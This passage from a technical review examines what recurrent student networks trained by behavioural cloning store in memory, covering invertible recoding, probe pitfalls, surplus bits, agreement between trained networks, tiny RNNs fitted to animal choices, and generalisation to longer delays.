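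Cloned students can leave traces that their teacher did not. In the two-decision task, a classifier could not identify the slot from the teacher's observations during the second wait (46 per cent accuracy, with chance at 50). But the gap between one student's arm positions for the two slots grew from 0.04 to 2.07 centimetres while it carried the object. Another example is the camera-guided student whose arm position recorded the slot cue but which then chose the slot at random.

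So cloning can produce traces other than the teacher's, but both cases are consistent with the claim that it doesn't favour them. The gaps are errors in copying, which the loss penalises. The students also trained on recordings in which the arm's position carried no information about the slot, so learning to use it would not have helped them copy the teacher. However, these students had recurrent codes, which could keep influencing the arm after the cue had gone. A feedforward student can start a trace in the arm's position only while the cue is visible.

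If the teacher acts at random, the loss may barely discourage the student from leaving a trace of the cue in its position. Suppose the teacher steps left or right with equal probability while the cue is visible. A student that gives left a probability of 0.51 after a left cue and 0.49 after a right cue adds only 0.0003 bits to its loss on that step. If it always takes its most probable action in closed loop, it steps left after every left cue and right after every right cue, so its position records the cue perfectly. But the teacher's position was unrelated to the cue in the recordings, so the student has not learned to infer the cue from its own position.

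DAgger could supply the missing practice, because the teacher would correct the student's own runs. If the student's position happened to reflect the cue, the student would learn from the teacher's answers at the junction to turn accordingly. But DAgger also scores each action separately, so it wouldn't reward the student for creating that trace.

The arm that recorded a slot without affecting the choice indirectly supports this reasoning, as do the agents that learned to use markers through rewards or evolution. None of these studies gave the same feedforward agent a way to leave marks and then compared cloning with rewards, so the difference between the two remains a prediction.

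## How far do matching actions fix what is inside the student?

Two recurrent students can take the same actions in every situation even though their hidden states look nothing alike. Take any student with update rule $f$ and action probabilities $\pi$, and any invertible function $\varphi$, meaning a function that never gives two hidden states the same value. A second student can then use the rules

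$$f'(h', o) = \varphi\big(f(\varphi^{-1}(h'), o)\big), \qquad \pi'(a \mid h', o) = \pi\big(a \mid \varphi^{-1}(h'), o\big).$$

The second student's update decodes its old state, applies the first student's update and encodes the result. If the first student starts in state $h_0$ and the second in $\varphi(h_0)$, the second student's state is $\varphi(h_t)$ at every step $t$. Both students have the same action probabilities after every history, including histories that never occurred in training, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

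With a discrete code, recoding means swapping labels. An exact student needs four memory states during the first wait of the two-decision task. With 16 labels available, it can label those states in 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 ways, and its actions are the same whichever labels it uses.

Ordinary networks can also change inside without changing their output. Renumbering the units of a GRU is one example. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) describes two more for linear networks. One is to rotate the hidden state, and the other is to divide the input weights by some number and multiply the readout weights by the same number. The second can make the network's internal activity arbitrarily small. But not every recoding is available to every network, because a recoded GRU may need an update that no GRU of that size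 can compute.

Recoding can also make probe results misleading. Write the grasp side as $s$ and the slot as $p$, each equal to +1 or −1. Suppose one student stores the pair $(s, p)$ and another stores $(s, sp)$. Both pairs hold the same information, because multiplying the two numbers in the second gives $p$. But a linear probe can recover the slot every time from the first student and at most three times in four from the second. A researcher who used only linear probes might wrongly conclude that the second student had a poor memory of the slot.

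### What exact students have in common

When compatibility is transitive, exact imitation determines which distinctions must be readable from the student's code and observation together. Recoding cannot remove these distinctions, because the student needs them to match the teacher's actions.

But a student can also store more. Suppose two students solve the two-decision task perfectly and act identically in every episode. After the grasp, the first remembers only the slot, so it has two memory states and carries 1 bit. The second also remembers which side it grasped from, so it has four states and carries 2 bits. One can work out the first student's state from the second's, but not the other way round, so they differ in what information they store, not just in its format.

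If the observations contain no trace of the slot, we can therefore infer from the actions alone that a student carries at least 1 bit through the second wait. We can't infer a maximum from them. The minimum we can infer is lower for a student that makes mistakes.

### What students leave out

In the hidden-mass task, copying the teacher during the grasp needs no memory, because the mass never affects the teacher's choices. Li and colleagues compared their plain students with students that also had to identify the mass from the same code. The table shows how many bits each group stored during the grasp. The students that had to identify the mass had larger codes, with 128 to 1,024 states, because 16 states can't distinguish more than 16 masses.

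| Possible masses | Bits needed to name the mass | Plain students | Students trained to identify the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.00 | 3.66 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.01 | 4.53 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.06 | 5.22 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.03 | 6.84 |
| 512 | 9 | 0.03 | 8.71 |

The plain students stored at most 0.04 bits about the mass. The small code wasn't the reason, because plain students with 64 states still stored no more than 0.13 bits in total with up to 32 masses. The penalty on stored information doesn't explain it either. Students without it stored 0.18 bits in total with 128 masses and 0.10 bits with 512, and only 0.02 of those bits were about the mass.

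The two groups in the table behaved differently. The plain students completed the task at least 91 per cent of the time, whereas the identifying students' success fell from 79 per cent with 4 masses to 19 per cent with 512. Only the students with a separate code for identifying the mass show that similar behaviour can go with very different memories. They completed the task 90 to 97 per cent of the time, close to the plain students' 99 per cent, but their extra code held between 4.1 and 6.0 bits that their choices didn't need.

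Students also ignored differences that the teacher ignored. In one task, the teacher acted partly at random, with the same action probabilities in two of the three hidden states. None of the 64 students trained on this task gave those two states different codes. Many stored nothing at all, and the rest stored only the distinction that affected the teacher's behaviour.

A student's memory depends on what it has to reproduce. In the signpost corridor, one of five possible drifts pushes the agent sideways. The drift affects the agent's future observations but not the teacher's future actions. Plain students stored 0.03 bits about the drift, and students that had to predict the teacher's future actions stored 0.01 bits. Students that also had to predict future observations stored 0.85 bits.

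These results come from discrete codes, which have little room for irrelevant information. An ordinary recurrent network has more room, and the imitation loss doesn't penalise it for storing irrelevant information. Its hidden state also responds to its inputs before any training, so a probe might find the mass there even if training never favoured storing it.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, tested whether ordinary networks discard irrelevant information. Their agents learned from rewards rather than by copying a teacher. The researchers added variables to a T-maze that drifted at random and had no effect on the best action. As training went on, the hidden states contained less information about these variables and more about the maze. But with four irrelevant variables, the hidden states still held more information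 about them than about the maze, which the researchers attribute to how unpredictable those variables were.

### What they keep after it is useful

Once the query has appeared in the memory chain, a student needs only one bit. Li and colleagues found that students with a two-bit context still held 1.91 bits on average after the query, and those with a three-bit context held 2.69. These averages cover only runs that passed the memory test, and they combine plain students with students trained on future behaviour. Nine of the 19 two-bit runs and seven of the 17 three-bit runs used plain students, but Li and colleagues don't give separate averages for them.

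The training loss gave the students almost no incentive to forget. The query appears only on the last step, and the penalty's weight was 0.001, so dropping a useless bit would have lowered the episode's total loss by only 0.001 bits.

Halfway through the delay, by contrast, all 87 passing runs on the memory chain and the T-maze stored exactly the required amount. This agreement is unsurprising, because the cue is the only thing that differs between episodes up to that point. A student with fixed weights therefore has nothing else to remember, and if it has kept the whole cue, its code rate must match the requirement.

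The two-decision task has more to remember, and plain students often kept more than they needed. After the grasp, the task requires 1 bit, but successful plain students carried an average of 1.53 bits without a penalty and 1.38 with one. Doubling the penalty lowered this to 1.26 bits, but the share of tasks they completed fell from 97 to 70 per cent. Five of six students that had trained with a temporary continuous state carried between 0.99 and 1.05 bits and still did well, so good performance doesn't require the surplus.

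Future-behaviour supervision produced a larger surplus when Li and colleagues left it on until the end of training. With a 20-step wait, these students carried 2.14 bits after the grasp, of which 1.16 were surplus. About half of the surplus, 0.56 bits, identified which quarter of its range the object's starting position had fallen in along one axis. The side the students had just used, which is the extra bit the imaginary second student carries, accounted for at most 0.02 bits.

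During the second wait, how far the arm moves each step depends on this starting position, which the student can no longer see. A student that must predict these movements several steps ahead makes smaller errors if it remembers the position.

Li and colleagues checked this explanation by recording new episodes in which the object always started in the same place. Students trained on these had a surplus of only 0.23 bits. These students were trained separately from the original ones, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much the original students stored about position. In another analysis, of a single step in the middle of the wait, the starting position accounted for at least 26 per cent of the surplus, and nobody has identified what accounts for the rest.

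Turning the supervision off before the end of training also removed most of the surplus. The students then stored at most 0.03 bits about the starting position and carried 1.17 bits in total. Both groups completed the task 90 per cent of the time, and most students in both passed the memory test, even though one group carried about one bit more than the other. The two groups are therefore a real counterpart to the two imaginary students.

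The starting position counts as surplus only because the 1-bit requirement covers the choice of slot and not the exact length of each movement.

### Do independently trained networks agree?

Two networks could store the same information in different forms. To measure how similar the stored information is, Lambrechts and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents with five types of recurrent unit. They then estimated the mutual information between each agent's hidden state and its belief, which is the probability of each possible situation given everything the agent has seen. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another, and invertible recoding doesn't change it.

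In a T-maze with a corridor of length 50, there are 51 positions and two possible places for the treasure, so an agent that remembers everything relevant to its situation distinguishes 102 cases. This takes $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. Agents whose hidden states held more information about the belief generally got higher returns, and no agent with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return.

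An exact imitator would need to remember far less, only the 1-bit cue. It can move forward without knowing its position because it can see when it has reached the junction. A Q-learning agent estimates future reward, which the task discounts by 2 per cent per step, so the right estimate depends on the distance to the treasure. This probably explains why the agents tracked their position. A student that only copies actions doesn't need to estimate reward, so its hidden state might look quite different even if it took the same route.

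The agents' hidden states also kept changing after their behaviour had stopped improving. In the mazes with irrelevant variables, the hidden states kept gaining information about the maze and losing information about the irrelevant variables long after the agents had reached the best possible return. Even a single network can therefore hold different information at different points in training while performing equally well.

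Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group, provide a second case for agreement in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained agents on mazes and video games with either rewards or evolution, using simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a more recent recurrent design. Each agent faced the same maze or level several times in a row. The researchers reset its position after each attempt, but not its hidden state. Once the agent had worked out what to do, its hidden state went round a closed loop. This happened in every combination of task, network and training method they tried.

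The loops were stable. Li, Wu and colleagues started two copies of a run with a tiny difference between them and measured the gap $\delta$ after each step. The average of

$$\log\frac{\delta_{t+1}}{\delta_t}$$

is negative if the gap shrinks and positive if it grows. It was negative for the trained agents and positive for networks with random weights. When the researchers disturbed either the hidden state or the agent's position, the hidden state soon returned to its loop. They also report that similar behaviours had loops of similar shapes.

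The set-up encourages such loops, as the researchers' explanation implies. An agent that repeats the same route receives roughly the same observations each time. If small differences in its hidden state die out, this repeated input pulls the state into a repeating pattern. So the loops show that these networks share a kind of stability, but they don't show whether two networks store a cue in the same way during a single delay. Larger differences can persist even when small ones die out. A student has to keep its states for "left" and "right" distinct throughout the corridor, and it can do that while correcting small errors in each.

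Other studies find clear differences between networks that do the same thing. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions despite producing the same outputs during training. The networks' dynamics fell into a handful of types. A network's activity in response to familiar inputs partly predicted its type, but its outputs on those inputs could not.

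*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that switch between rhythms. It also describes earlier work in which some networks trained on a working-memory task stored information in how strongly their units were active, while others stored it in the timing of an oscillation. The method a network used depended on its starting weights and training settings.

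Independent training runs may understate the variety of internal solutions, since they all share the same training method. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), the researchers trained networks one after another and penalised each one if its activity could be predicted linearly from the activity of earlier ones. Networks trained the usual way held information in a fixed or slowly changing pattern of activity. Those trained with the penalty solved the same tasks but tended to keep the information in patterns that changed throughout the delay.

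Qian and Pehlevan explain why ordinary training favours the steady pattern. Their networks receive a number in a brief pulse and have to output it after a delay $\tau$. The output at other times doesn't matter. One solution holds the number in a single pattern of activity that hardly fades. It needs only small weights, but the units have to stay active throughout the delay. Another solution passes the number along a chain of patterns, each amplifying it, so it reaches the output on time. This keeps activity low for most of the delay but needs large weights.

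Adding units to a chain can make its total activity as small as one likes. Qian and Pehlevan prove that with $N$ units the total can't be less than $\tau/N$, in units set by the size of the input, and they construct a chain that comes within a factor of about three of this limit. But the low-activity networks are very sensitive to noise.

Both solutions give the same answer at the required moment, but gradient descent from small starting weights finds the steady one. Several trained networks may therefore agree because they share a training method rather than because the task has only one solution.

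In the chain-like networks, the activity patterns that vary most are not the ones that most influence the output. A weak pattern early in the chain can matter more than a strong one near the end, because the network will amplify it. A researcher who kept only the strongest patterns might therefore discard the memory.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Huang and colleagues compared 3,400 networks trained on four tasks, including remembering switches and comparing two signals across a delay. More complex tasks made the networks' internal dynamics more alike but their weights less alike, while larger networks were more alike in both respects. How similar two networks are therefore depends on the task and on whether one compares information, dynamics or weights.

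Actions reveal less about a teacher than partial recordings of its internal activity do, and even matching those recordings may not settle how the teacher works. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian and colleagues trained student networks to reproduce the activity of some of the units in a simulated teacher network. The students could develop attractors (stable patterns that the activity settles into) that the teacher didn't have. So a student that appears to hold information in a steady pattern might be copying a teacher that passes the information along a chain.

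### Tiny networks fitted to animals and people

Psychologists and neuroscientists face the same problem when the teacher is an animal or a person. They can record what an animal chooses, but they want to know how it decides. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (*Nature*, 2025), Ji-An, Benna and Mattar trained recurrent networks with one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people.

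The data came from six tasks in which the subject learns from rewards. In a typical task, the subject repeatedly chooses between two options, and the better option occasionally changes without warning. The network receives the previous choice and its outcome, and is trained to assign a high probability to the subject's next choice. This is essentially behavioural cloning with an animal or a person as the teacher, except that the network's own decisions don't matter. The tiny networks often predicted choices better than standard cognitive models and about as well as much larger networks.

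With so few units, one can plot everything that a network carries from one trial to the next. Standard models provide a useful comparison. Many of them keep an estimate $v$ of how good an option is and update it by

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha(r - v),$$

where $r$ is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. After a reward, $v$ changes by $\alpha(1 - v)$. On a graph of the change against the current value, this is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. If a fitted network produces a curve instead, the subject's choices suggest that outcomes count for more at some levels of preference than at others. Ji-An and colleagues found learning rates that varied in this way, which a model with a fixed $\alpha$ would miss.

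Recoding is less of a problem when the network has only one unit. The unit's activity has no natural scale, but the network's preference does, because it can be expressed as the log-odds of choosing one option over the other. The way each outcome shifts these log-odds fully describes the network's memory, and any other network with the same choice probabilities would show the same shifts. With two or more units, the log-odds no longer capture the network's entire memory, and the individual units again have no fixed meaning.

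The number of units also gives an estimate of how complicated the animal's behaviour is, but not of how much the animal remembers. If a second unit improves the predictions and a third doesn't, two changing quantities are enough to account for the choices, as far as the data can show. The animal might spread one of those quantities over thousands of neurons, or remember many things about the session that never affect its choices. It might also use a third quantity so rarely that the recordings contain too little evidence of it.

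A single unit with continuous activity can take many values, so it could distinguish more than two pasts. The number of units therefore does not translate directly into bits.

One to four units are enough here, although GRUs with four and eight units failed to learn the T-maze from a scripted teacher. As in Mode Counter, the network uses what it stores almost at once, because the last outcome usually affects the next choice. This short delay may be why such small networks succeed here, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show that it is.

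### Longer delays and new situations

Two students that differ only by an invertible recoding act alike everywhere, but students that match the teacher on the recorded episodes may act differently on others. Suppose every training corridor has ten cells or fewer. One student holds the cue indefinitely, while another holds it for ten steps and then erases it. Both have the same imitation loss and would pass any test at the trained lengths, but the second has to guess in a corridor of eleven cells.

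Qian and Pehlevan's two solutions give a less artificial example. Suppose a chain has $N$ links, and the signal enters at one end and is read out at the other. If every link fades at the rate $N/\tau$, the strength of the output at time $t$ is proportional to

$$t^{N-1}e^{-Nt/\tau}.$$

With 20 links, the output after twice the intended delay $\tau$ is $2^{19}e^{-20}$, or about 0.1 per cent, of its value at $\tau$. After half the delay it is about 4 per cent. A network that holds the number in one slowly fading pattern would give nearly the right answer at all three times, but a test at $\tau$ alone would not distinguish the two networks.

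The solution that training usually finds doesn't always generalise best. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, some networks that were pushed away from the usual solution did better in difficult conditions outside their training. Both kinds of network had learned the training task, so their performance on it would not have shown this advantage.

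Li and colleagues don't report testing any student on a longer delay than the one it trained on. It is therefore unknown whether a GRU trained at 20 cells would still have the cue at 50, or whether the students that failed at longer delays could have succeeded if they had learned the task at a shorter one. The curriculum, which moved students from a short delay to longer ones, doesn't answer this, because the students trained again at each new length. Li and colleagues also don't test whether a student that has learned to remember a cue can use it in a different task.

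The experiments provide some evidence on smaller changes. In the hidden-mass task, the training episodes included only 352 of the 512 possible masses. Plain students still completed the task 99 per cent of the time, the same as when training covered every mass. This kind of generalisation is fairly easy, since the student can ignore the mass when choosing an action. Sorting unseen numbers into quarters in the displayed-number task is slightly harder, and nearly all plain students managed it.

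Results were less stable when the student had to pick out a few relevant distinctions from many displayed values in the two-decision task. Li and colleagues trained students on this version using future-behaviour supervision. With 128 values, five of eight students still had the slot when they needed it on the original recordings, but only three did on fresh ones. With 512 values, all of which appeared in training, two students still had it on the original recordings and none did on fresh ones. The delay was the same in both sets, so these students had learned something that worked on particular episodes without fully learning the rule behind them.
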